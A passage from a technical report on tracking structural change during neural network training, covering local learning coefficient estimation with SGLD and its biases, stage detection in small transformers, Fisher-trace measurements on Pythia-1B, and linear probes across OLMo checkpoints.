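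The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the samples favor low loss, and the localization strength γ controls how strongly they stay near the checkpoint. When β = 1/ln n, the average of n L_n over the samples agrees with the free energy in its leading terms, so subtracting n L_n(w*) and dividing by ln n gives the coefficient of ln n in the free energy. Lau and colleagues proved this agreement for the distribution with the γ term. They only conjecture that the coefficient is the true LLC, under conditions on γ that they have not worked out.

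To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Copy the checkpoint and start a chain at w = w*.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a random batch of training data.
3. Replace w with w − (η/2)[nβ g + γ(w − w*)] and add random noise with variance η to every weight. Here η is the step size.
4. Record the batch loss and go back to step 2.
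5. After enough steps, throw away the early losses and average the rest over all chains.
6. Subtract the loss of the checkpoint itself and multiply by nβ.

The sampling chains run on copies of the model, so the procedure doesn't affect the training run. It needs only the current weights and some data, so a team could in principle use it during training.

### Checking the estimator by hand

Two of the examples above are simple enough to check. Here t stands for nβ, and setting γ = 0 removes the pull. For the loss w², the samples have density proportional to exp(−tw²), which is a normal distribution with variance 1/(2t). The average of w² is therefore 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2.

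For w⁴, let Z be the integral of exp(−tw⁴) over all w. Substituting w = s/t^(1/4) shows that Z equals a constant times t^(−1/4). The average of w⁴ is −d(ln Z)/dt, or 1/(4t), and multiplying by t gives 1/4. In both cases t cancels, so any temperature would give the right answer.

Without a pull, though, an unused parameter would drift forever, and in a real network the chain could wander off to a different solution. The pull prevents this at the cost of a bias. For the loss aw², it reduces the variance of the samples to 1/(2at + γ), and the estimate becomes

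λ̂ = at / (2at + γ)

This is close to 1/2 for steep directions, but only 1/4 when a = γ/(2t), and close to zero for directions much flatter than that. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for the Pythia models. With those values, the formula gives 0.48 for 100w² and 0.08 for w², although the true value is 0.5 for both. For w⁴, the estimate is about 0.001, and the true value is 0.25.

A strong pull thus restores some of the dependence on curvature that the LLC was meant to remove. As the pull grows stronger, the samples approach Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. Lau and colleagues point out that averaging the loss over such noise approximately measures the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and they contrast this with their own method, in which the loss influences where the samples fall.

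### Choosing the settings

The main evidence that the sampling works comes from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step in between. They are the most realistic networks whose true learning coefficients are known from theory. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of them, with up to about 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely followed the theoretical values. The agreement also held at weights found by ordinary training. However, Lau and colleagues had to tune the sampler separately for each range of model sizes, and some chains still diverged.

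Samplers for language models use very different settings. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 2 9B, where the goal was to estimate susceptibilities, which use the same samples as the local learning coefficient. The last column of the table uses the formula above to give the steepness a at which the estimate for aw² falls to half its true value.

| Study and model | nβ | γ | Steepness at which aw² counts for half |
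|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters | about 72,000 | 1 | 0.000007 |
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia | 30 | 300 | 5 |
| *Patterning in Practice*, Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 50,000 | 83 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the scale of the weights differs between models. Even so, the estimator's success on deep linear networks is little evidence that it is accurate at settings so far from the ones used there.

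The inverse temperature used in practice differs from the theoretical choice, β = 1/ln n, which is impractical with large datasets. With that choice, the multiplier nβ grows almost in proportion to n, and the steps must shrink to keep the chain stable. Hoogland and colleagues found that the gradient term then dominates the noise, so the chain needs larger batches and many more steps. They replaced n with the batch size m and used nβ = m/ln m, which is about 22 for a batch of 100.

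Lower values of nβ let the samples move further from the checkpoint. The estimator is nβ times the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the sampled models were on average 3.3 nats worse than the checkpoint. That is a large drop in ability, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit of very small increases in loss. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof that temperature acts like the resolution of a microscope on the loss landscape, but they say the effect is not yet fully understood.

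The localization strength γ also has to suit the loss landscape. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* describes the aim as covering the volume of one minimum without reaching its neighbors. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler settings on a fixed trained model and found that the estimate changed log-linearly with γ at every step size tried. Two LLC values are therefore comparable only if they were estimated with the same settings.

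According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. Steps that are too small keep the chain near its starting point and make the estimate too low, while steps that are too large cause numerical errors that inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge. As a check, they calculate how often an exact sampler would have accepted the same steps, and aim for 90% to 95%. A lower rate is a sign of numerical error, which smaller steps reduce.

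Each recorded loss is one draw, and draws within a chain resemble one another, so researchers run several chains. The loss should rise from the checkpoint's value and level off, and only draws after that point should count. Lau and colleagues warn that if the loss is still drifting upward, even slowly, the estimate can be far too low. They ran 10,000 to 50,000 steps on the deep linear networks and kept the last tenth. Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of only 100 or 200 steps. Hoogland and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same sequence of batches and random noise to make the curves of estimates over training less jagged.

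Most recent work uses preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size to each weight. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and takes smaller steps where gradients have been large, with the noise scaled to match. Plain SGLD uses one step size for all weights, which must be small enough for the most sensitive ones, so the others barely move. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared five samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters and known volume scaling, and preconditioned SGLD performed best. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* also found it better than plain SGLD on small deep linear networks.

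### Estimates in the middle of training

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run is generally not at one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a plain slope. If the loss near the checkpoint is a straight line with gradient g, the samples slide downhill until the pull stops them, and the estimate is

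λ̂ = −(nβ)² |g|² / γ

A slope produces a negative complexity estimate, whose size depends on the sampler's settings. With a gradient of length 1 and the Pythia settings, the estimate is −3, which is small beside the several hundred that Urdshals and colleagues report. With γ = 1, it would be −900. This dependence on γ may partly explain why Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once the pull was strong enough. They regard the stability as an open theoretical problem. A team choosing γ has to balance two errors, because a stronger pull reduces the slope's effect on the estimate but also hides the flatter directions.

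Cai tested an alternative that multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)², so it doesn't need the checkpoint's own loss. This also gives 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, but on a slope it gives a positive error of the same size. Random differences between batches also inflate the variance, so Cai scored each sampled model on several batches and subtracted the variance they added. In five small networks trained to read handwritten digits, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate at epoch 40. The noise distorted the shape of the curves as well as their level. All five corrected curves dipped in mid-training and then rose, while the uncorrected ones kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100.

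Some researchers avoid SGLD. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localizing term ad hoc and estimates the local volume more directly from a small number of samples. Its method measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the checkpoint's, so the checkpoint doesn't have to be a minimum of the training loss.

For language models there is no true value to compare the estimates with. Urdshals and colleagues consider their own estimates unrealistic because they are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. They also list gaps in the theory of SGLD, whose guarantees rely on conditions, such as long chains and shrinking steps, that don't hold for all neural networks. They therefore keep the settings fixed and compare checkpoints of one model, relying more on how the estimate changes than on its size. This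 assumes that the bias doesn't distort the comparison.

That assumption can fail. Suppose training makes one direction steeper, from w² to 100w², and changes nothing else. The true LLC stays at 1/2, but at the Pythia settings the estimate rises from 0.08 to 0.48. Sharper curvature could therefore raise the curve without any change in how many weights matter. Repeating the measurement at several values of γ is a sensible precaution. Cai did this with four values in each of the five runs, and the dip and rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations.

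The choice of sampler settings can also rely on hindsight. Hoogland and colleagues chose theirs with a sweep on final checkpoints, then tested them on some earlier ones because settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge near the beginning. During a live run, a team would have to either reuse settings from a smaller or earlier run or retune along the way. The right step size changes with model size, so settings from a smaller run may not transfer, and retuning breaks the comparison with earlier estimates.

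### One component or one kind of text

A single LLC for the whole model can't show which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a refined LLC with two options. The first freezes every weight outside a chosen component, such as an attention head, and measures volume only over the component's own weights. The second measures the loss on a different distribution of text, such as computer code. The two can be combined, for example to estimate the LLC of one head on code. The sampler is nearly the same, except that it updates only the chosen weights and takes its batches from the chosen text.

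Refined LLCs don't add up to the LLC of the whole. In the (u+v)² example, freezing either parameter at zero leaves a parabola in the other, so each has a refined LLC of 1/2, but the pair's LLC is also 1/2. With u²v², freezing either parameter at zero makes the loss zero for every value of the other, so each has a refined LLC of 0, but the pair's LLC is 1/2. A head can therefore look unimportant alone and still matter in combination with another, as heads in a circuit do.

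Changing the text also makes the problem with minima worse, since weights that minimize the training loss may not minimize the loss on code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify whether a checkpoint is a minimum or guarantee that their estimates for transformers are accurate, but they expect the estimates to rank heads correctly by refined LLC.

Susceptibilities measure how a component responds to a small change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start from a mixture in which a fraction h of the training text comes from another source. Let φ be the rise in loss when only the component's weights move away from the checkpoint. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. Changing h multiplies each sample's probability by exp(−nβh(L′ − L)), where L′ is the loss on the other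 text. Differentiating gives

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

The covariance is computed over samples drawn for the original text, so one set of chains can be used for many sources. The average of φ is closely related to the component's refined LLC, and a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC changes as the data shifts.

The other source can be as small as a single token in its context, in which case L′ is the loss on that token. For example, a model might have one weight and an overall loss of w². If the loss on some token is 3w², moving the weight raises that token's loss more than average, and without the pull χ = −1/(nβ)². If the token's loss is −w², moving the weight lowers it, and χ = +1/(nβ)². Baker and colleagues accordingly interpret a negative value, measured relative to the component's average over tokens, as a sign that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive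 value as a sign that it suppresses the token.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) collects one such number for every attention head, so each token in context has a list of responses. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar lists, so grouping the lists can reveal patterns that nobody specified beforehand. The numbers come from the same kind of chains as the LLC, so they also depend on the temperature, the pull and the step size.

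## What local learning coefficient estimates have detected

An LLC curve is useful for monitoring only if its bends coincide with changes that other evidence confirms. In the most thorough check so far, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a very small language model, with two layers and about 3 million parameters, on part of the Pile, a public text collection, and estimated the LLC from saved checkpoints. The model had attention heads but no MLPs, the feedforward layers that hold many of an ordinary transformer's weights. Olsson and colleagues had already described how induction heads form in such models, so the researchers had at least one known event to look for.

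### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues divided the run into five stages, with boundaries where the LLC curve went flat. To find the boundaries, they smoothed the noisy estimates and calculated the slope against the logarithm of the training step. They ended a stage where the slope reached zero, or where it came close to zero as the curve flattened without changing direction.

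| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What other measurements showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams, use of token position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

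For the first stage, they compared the model's predictions with how often one token follows another in the training data. The match was closest around step 900, when the cross-entropy was only 0.3 nats above its lowest possible value.

In the second stage, the model began to use token positions. Ablating the position embedding (the learned vectors that represent each position) barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. The model also became much better at predicting the last token of common three- and four-token sequences, compared with ordinary tokens at the same position.

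The induction circuit develops in the third and fourth stages, LM3 and LM4. On random sequences, two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the preceding token during both stages. Two second-layer heads began to match prefixes during LM4, and the in-context learning score improved at the same time. This evidence comes from attention patterns and behavior, so it is weaker than what ablating the heads would provide.

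The first four stages appeared in all five runs trained with different seeds. In three of those runs, LM5 split into two stages, but the LLC estimates are noisy that late in training, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the split. LM5 takes up two-thirds of the run. The researchers measured no significant changes during it, but they don't rule out changes that their measurements missed.

The first version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), also looked for boundaries using the model's outputs. It plotted the training run as a path, as Olsson and colleagues did with token losses, and looked for distinctive turns. It found turns at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, near the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000, but none at the other two boundaries.

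### Why the boundaries came too late to warn

All of these boundaries are retrospective, because the smoothing used the complete curve and a plateau is recognizable only once later checkpoints show that the curve has flattened. Hoogland and colleagues note that the result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether one uses steps or their logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must be to count as flat. The procedure runs automatically once these choices are made, but a team would have to make them before the run.

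A plateau also tends to mark the end of a change, and the induction heads had already formed by step 17,000. The boundary at step 6,500 came before most of their growth, but an alarm there would have had to detect the start of a 1.57 fall after a rise of about 49. The team would also have needed a reason to connect a small fall with induction heads.

The size of a change in the LLC also doesn't show how important the change is. About 85% of the net rise came in the first two stages, when the model was learning short-range statistics. The induction circuit accounts for about 12%, though it matters far more for what the model can do with a long context.

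### Structure can form while the LLC falls

The second model that Hoogland and colleagues studied provides a stronger reason to track the LLC alongside the loss. It was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples in its context. Each sequence contained input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output. The LLC rose by 149 between steps 1,000 and 40,000, as the model learned to infer the rule. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the LLC fell by about 56, while the loss improved by only 0.12.

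During that long fall, the model got worse at sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalization layer also shrank to zero, so many other weights no longer affected the output. The researchers suspect this explains part of the fall. A team watching only the average loss would have seen a slight improvement. The loss curve shows the boundary at step 40,000 but not the one at 126,000, when the collapse spread to earlier layers.

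*Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* likewise found that the LLC fell in a small transformer as its attention heads specialized. An alarm that responds only to rises would therefore miss some structural changes. The theory doesn't yet explain the falls well. In its standard examples of transitions, the loss falls and the LLC rises, although a fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy.

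LLC estimates have also tracked grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it generalizes to new ones. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact LLC formulas for networks with quadratic activations and reports that changes in the LLC during training track the start of generalization. Wang and colleagues used their refined LLC to follow each attention head of a two-layer model separately. The curves diverged as the heads took on different roles, and the researchers used these curves to find a previously unidentified circuit for multigrams, which are patterns of several tokens.

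The journal version of the stage study is more cautious than the preprint. Its title uses "and" in place of "Drives" from an earlier title, and the authors call the link between the LLC and development suggestive. They expect plateaus to separate only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning.

### Twenty runs of a toy model

None of these experiments measured how often the LLC moves when no new structure forms. The closest test used a toy model of superposition, a small network that compresses a list of features, most of them zero at any time, through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. Toy models should be an easy case for the LLC. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an essay by researchers who work on LLC estimation, lists them among the places where predicted transitions are easiest to confirm, and says that transitions in larger models are probably common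 but hidden.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied the case where the narrow layer has two dimensions. They found that the loss has zero slope at certain arrangements where the features point to the corners of a regular polygon. Their theory indicates that the LLCs of these arrangements determine when a Bayesian learner switches from one to another as it sees more data.

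A critic later trained 20 copies of such a network with the same settings and different seeds, looking for a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix (roughly the number of dimensions the network uses) from about 1.81 to 2.00. Only about a quarter of the runs had a plateau followed by a clean jump. In those runs, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run, but it did not respond when the features themselves emerged much earlier, around step 700.

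The critic then made the features less sparse, so the network kept exactly two of them and no transition occurred. The LLC drifted about three times as far as with the usual sparsity.

The shortage of clean jumps reflects the toy model's behavior more than a weakness in the LLC, which can't detect jumps that don't occur. But because there were so few, the positive result is based on about five runs. The language model looks more regular, since its first four stages appeared with every seed.

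The drift without a transition is a more serious problem, because it means that a large change in the LLC isn't enough to show that a circuit has formed. An alarm triggered by total change would have fired on the wrong runs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because changing the sparsity changes the data, on which the LLC depends. It also measured total drift, whereas the stage boundaries came from plateaus. A better test would apply the same plateau rule to runs with and without a transition and count the boundaries in each.

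### Compressibility in larger models

Urdshals and colleagues tested LLC estimates on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by comparing the estimates with how coarsely they could round the models' weights. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number that raised the loss by at most 0.5 nats. A model with a higher LLC should need more values, because a smaller share of nearby weight settings keeps its loss low.

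Over a large range of checkpoints, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98. The researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits.

Rounding requires no sampling chain, yet it put the fitted checkpoints in nearly the same order as the LLC estimates. This agreement supports the estimator, since there is no true LLC to check against. However, rounding also disturbs the weights, so the agreement shows that the estimates reflect how well a model tolerates disturbance, which may not be the same as the exponent λ.

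This correlation doesn't show that the LLC detects stages. Both quantities rose during training, and two steadily rising quantities can correlate closely without sharing any particular event. If both curves flattened for 20,000 steps and then rose again, the points would still lie on the same line. Testing for stages would require a separate record of when circuits formed.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

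In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) supplied such a record for one task. They identified a circuit by intervening on the model, without using geometric measurements. Then they measured the geometry of every attention head and MLP at all 154 Pythia-1B checkpoints and checked whether each component's geometry changed when its causal role did.

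The task was to close nested brackets, as in ( [ ] ). When the next token is a closing bracket, it has to match the most recent bracket still open. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a list of open brackets, so the researchers knew what information a circuit should carry at each position. By the end of training, the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually allowed at that point. Among the four types of closing bracket, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

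The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. Early components encode each token and track the open brackets, heads in later layers read off the required bracket type, and the last MLPs shape the prediction. When the researchers removed the 24 dimensions of activity that represent the open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 dimensions left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

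Pythia-1B learned the task gradually and only partly. The experiment therefore tests whether geometry tracks the growth of a circuit, but it can't show whether geometry would reveal an abrupt change.

### The Fisher trace

The main geometric measure in the study is the Fisher trace, which describes how strongly small random changes to a component's weights alter the model's predictions. Let u be a change to those weights, with each entry measured in units of the typical weight in its matrix. Let K(u) be the average KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the original next-token predictions to the altered ones. For small changes,

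K(u) ≈ ½ uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvalues μᵢ give the steepness of K in independent directions. Ji and colleagues define the Fisher trace as

A = ½ tr F = ½ Σ μᵢ

although many authors leave out the factor of ½. If u is random noise with standard deviation r in every entry, the average of K is about r²A. One first-layer head had A = 0.054 at the end of training. Random changes of about 10% of a typical weight in that head would therefore shift the predictions by about 0.0005 nats.

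K compares the model with itself, so it is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative anywhere. Every checkpoint is therefore an exact minimum of K, even midway through training. This avoids the slopes that can make an ordinary LLC estimate negative.

The Fisher trace is closely related to the LLC estimate. If K is quadratic, adding up the earlier formula for aw² over all directions gives the estimate with inverse temperature τ and pull γ = 1/r²:

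λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

When every τr²μᵢ is small, this is approximately τr²A, so the LLC estimate is roughly proportional to the Fisher trace. A direction with large τr²μᵢ adds about ½ however steep it is, so the estimate then reflects how many directions the data constrain.

Suppose a component has three directions with eigenvalues 4, 0.1 and 0. Its Fisher trace is 2.05 and its LLC is 1. If training doubles the first eigenvalue, the trace rises to 4.05 and the LLC stays at 1. If training raises the third eigenvalue from 0 to 0.1, the trace rises only to 2.10, but the LLC rises to 1.5. The trace is therefore better for detecting that an existing mechanism has grown stronger, while the LLC is better for detecting that new weights have come into use.

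In practice an LLC estimate may not make this distinction. With r = 0.1 and τ = 1,000, Ji and colleagues found that LLC estimates and the Fisher trace ranked the 144 components almost identically (rank correlation 0.997). They also calculated the count at much higher values of τ, but it did not level off. Each tenfold increase in τr² between 10,000 and 1,000,000 roughly quadrupled the count, because the eigenvalues decline gradually toward zero, with no gap between constrained and free directions.

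### How closely the geometry followed the circuit

For each component, the researchers compared changes in the Fisher trace between neighboring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablating the component. They adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The rank correlation had a median of 0.51 and was positive for 97% of the components.

Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The correlation between a component's Fisher trace and the median ablation curve of all components was 0.50, almost the same as with the component's own curve. With the curve of a random other component, it was 0.26. The circuit's components did not stand out either, with a median of 0.56 against 0.49 for the rest. A change in one head's Fisher trace is therefore weak evidence that this head in particular has taken on a new role.

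A component's Fisher trace can change even when the component itself contributes nothing to the change, because the trace also depends on the inputs the component receives from earlier layers and on how later layers use its output. Ji and colleagues combined weights from neighboring checkpoints and found that a late rise in the Fisher trace came almost entirely from changes in the inputs. Changes to the components' own weights alone would have lowered it.

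Two other measurements were more specific. The gain Fisher measures how much the predictions change when a component's whole output is made slightly larger or smaller. Its changes had a median correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's own ablation effect, and only 0.12 with the model-wide median. The high correlation is partly expected, because ablation also rescales the output, to zero. The gain Fisher can be thought of as a very mild ablation, so it is useful for logging a component's importance but provides little independent confirmation of ablation results.

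The other was the count of constrained directions at τr² = 1,000,000. It was fairly specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 for changes, but the correlation was much lower inside the circuit (0.09) than outside it (0.47). As the circuit's components became more important, they mostly had larger effects along directions that the data already constrained, which doesn't raise the count. This makes the count less useful to a team that wants to follow a known circuit.

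Redundant heads caused a different failure. At step 32,000, ablating all eight first-layer heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80 logits, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated reasonably well with the sum of the single ablation effects (0.71), but almost not at all with the joint effect (0.03).

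The agreement also weakened on ordinary text. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between LLC estimates and ablation effects was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural contexts. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on such text. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when the team added noise of the same absolute size to every weight instead of scaling it to each matrix. Anyone who uses such a ranking to decide which heads to examine should check whether it changes with the noise scaling.

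### Sampling chains that leave the model behind

Ji and colleagues kept their main measurements local by accepting only weight changes that left the predictions nearly intact. They also ran ordinary SGLD chains, none of which ended in the region where predictions were preserved. In a sweep with their own settings, the typical chain ended with its weights displaced by 4.8 times their usual size. With the settings of a standard software package for LLC estimation, the displacement was about 3 or 7 times their usual size, depending on the step size.

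On the bracket task, the original model had a loss of 1.38 nats at the final checkpoint. The models sampled in the first sweep averaged 10.56, close to the 10.8 expected from guessing evenly among all tokens. A stronger pull toward the original weights kept the samples close enough only when γ was about 700,000. At that strength the loss had almost no influence on the chain, so the estimate amounts to the Fisher trace.

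Chains that travel this far can produce a believable curve that is only the loss curve upside down. This happens when the sampled models have about the same high loss at every checkpoint, because the estimate is then roughly a constant minus the checkpoint's own loss. In the sweep, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the loss, although the match was looser after step 2,000. The estimates for single components partly followed the growth of a feature that linear probes could read, and were not just copies of the loss.

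These chains used plain SGLD. Urdshals and colleagues used preconditioned SGLD with other settings, so the distances don't apply to their work. But their estimates raise a similar concern, since values in the hundreds imply that the sampled models' loss was several nats higher than the checkpoint's.

The stages in the two small models are harder to dismiss as an inverted loss curve. The LLC fell along with the loss in LM3 and through most of the regression run, whereas an inverted loss curve would have risen. A team that logs the LLC should plot it against the negative of the loss, and record the average loss of the sampled models and how far their weights have moved.

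### When to log the Fisher trace instead

The Fisher trace is the better choice when an LLC estimate would need such a strong pull, or such a low inverse temperature, that it would rank components the same way as the Fisher trace. Estimating the trace doesn't require a sampling chain, which can diverge or wander off. A team can draw a next token from the model's own predictions, compute the gradient of its log probability, and add up the squared entries. The average over many tokens is tr F. Using the actual next token instead gives a different quantity that also depends on how wrong the model is.

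The LLC is worth the extra trouble for detecting whether weights have come into or gone out of use, provided that the chains stay close to the checkpoint. The Fisher trace could miss such changes because it is dominated by the steepest directions and ignores those in which K rises only as the fourth power. In the regression transformer, two related measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, revealed only one of the four stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found with the LLC.

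Before logging the Fisher trace during a run, a team also has to choose the units for weight changes. Ji and colleagues measured these changes relative to the size of the weights at the final checkpoint, which isn't available during a run. In those units, the Fisher trace of the third layer's MLP fell from 2.80 at the start of training to 0.51 at the end. Relative to the weights' size at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.13 to 0.51. A team could use the weights' size at an early checkpoint as a fixed unit and also log the trace relative to their current size, to avoid mistaking weight growth for a change in the circuit.

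## Linear probes on hidden activations

Loss curves and LLC estimates can show that a model has changed, but they rarely show what it has learned. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to predict one chosen property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's hidden activations. These activations are the vectors that each layer computes for each token. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations carry information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

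To follow a property over training, a team chooses a fixed set of labeled texts and repeats the same steps at each checkpoint:

1. Run the texts through the model and save the activations at every layer.
2. Reduce each text to one vector h per layer, either by averaging over its tokens or by taking the last token.
3. On part of the texts, fit weights w and an offset b for each layer, so that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other.
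4. Measure accuracy on the remaining texts.

The procedure needs only the current checkpoint, so a team can use it during a run. The pretraining results below are all retrospective, because the researchers worked from saved public checkpoints.

### Refitting a probe or carrying it forward

A team can fit a new probe at each checkpoint or keep using an old one. Refitting shows how well a linear classifier can do on the current activations. If the refitted probe's accuracy falls, the property has become harder to read linearly at that layer, although it may now be encoded nonlinearly or in another layer.

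A probe trained on an earlier checkpoint may lose accuracy even though the model still encodes the property. Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the first one encodes the property, so the probe has w = (1, 0). If further training swaps the coordinates throughout the network, the model's outputs stay the same, but the old probe's accuracy falls to chance. Refitting the probe gives w = (0, 1) and restores the original accuracy.

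*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tracked probe accuracy while an Olmo 3 7B model was trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The probe had to identify which task a prompt assigned to an entity. A probe fitted on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4% accuracy, while refitted probes fell only to 79.2%. About half of the original probe's loss therefore came from a mismatch with the changed model, which refitting corrected.

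The mismatch can also grow much faster. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that old probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The researchers restored them without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a matrix M and a shift c such that

h_old ≈ M h_new + c

Substituting this into the old probe gives a new linear probe with weights Mᵀw and offset w·c + b. The correction worked in all nine cases. A pure rotation corrected only about half of the drift, so the activations had also stretched or sheared. The method requires keeping the old activations or checkpoint. If a team already has a fixed labeled set, refitting the probe is simpler.

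### Early saturation in OLMo 2

The densest probing record for early pretraining comes from Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*. It covers 37 checkpoints from Ai2's early rerun of OLMo 2 1B, from step 0 to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. The probes had to separate the two sides of sentence pairs in four datasets:

- Moral words: someone "betrayed" or "greeted" a woman.
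- Sentiment: the food was "excellent" or "terrible".
- Compositional moral meaning: someone lied to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother. Neither word settles the matter without the rest of the sentence.
- Syntax: "the finished report" or "finished the report" after "She handed".

Reblitz-Richardson defined onset as the first checkpoint at which mean accuracy across all 16 layers reached 70%. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains, with no language model.

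| Property | Onset step | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Compositional moral meaning | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

Accuracy on moral words was already near 95% at step 4,000 and barely changed over the next 32,000 steps. A team that logged only this curve would have had no signal for most of the period.

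The early onset also mainly shows how soon the model's activations separate words like "betrayed" from words like "greeted", since the words alone give 86%. The order of onset across the four datasets exactly matches how well the words alone predict the label, so it may reflect the difficulty of the datasets more than the order in which the model learned things. The order of the last two is also uncertain, because compositional onset ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on how Reblitz-Richardson split the data, and the syntax figure comes from a single split.

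A transfer test gives better evidence for compositional meaning. The pairs fall into four types, according to whether the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles decide the moral meaning. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their deciding words. At the final checkpoint of the full OLMo 2 1B run, the probe reached 84.8% accuracy and the word-only classifier 59.8%. In the early rerun, transfer accuracy rose from 55% at initialization to 78% at step 5,000 and leveled off near 82% by step 9,000. The activations evidently came to combine information from several words, but the test included no intervention, so it doesn't identify a circuit that combines them.

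### Fragility and the size of activations

The two groups of activations may keep moving apart even after the probe's accuracy levels off. Reblitz-Richardson tried to detect this by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the test activations. The critical noise σ* is the smallest σ at which the trained probe's accuracy drops below 60%, and a representation with a low σ* is fragile.

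In a simple case, every test example lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at a distance d. With noise, accuracy is Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy falls to 60% when d/σ is about 0.25, so σ* is about 4d. If training doubles all the activations, d and σ* also double, although the two groups are no easier to tell apart.

Differences in activation size account for most of the apparent changes in fragility in OLMo 2. Averaged over layers, the critical noise for moral words fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which seemed to be a change that accuracy did not reveal. Late layers also appeared far more robust than early ones, but their activations were about eight times as large. Reblitz-Richardson then rescaled the activations at every layer and checkpoint to the same root-mean-square size and refitted the probes. After rescaling, the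 average critical noise was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. At the last checkpoint, the ratio of critical noise in late layers to that in early layers fell from about 7 to about 2, and differences in the shape of the activations could explain the remaining gap.

Reblitz-Richardson still recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within one layer, arguing that the scale there is fixed. That is risky when comparing checkpoints, because rescaling removed a trend over training as well as a difference between layers. A team that logs fragility should rescale the noise every time. It can also log activation size directly, which requires no labels.

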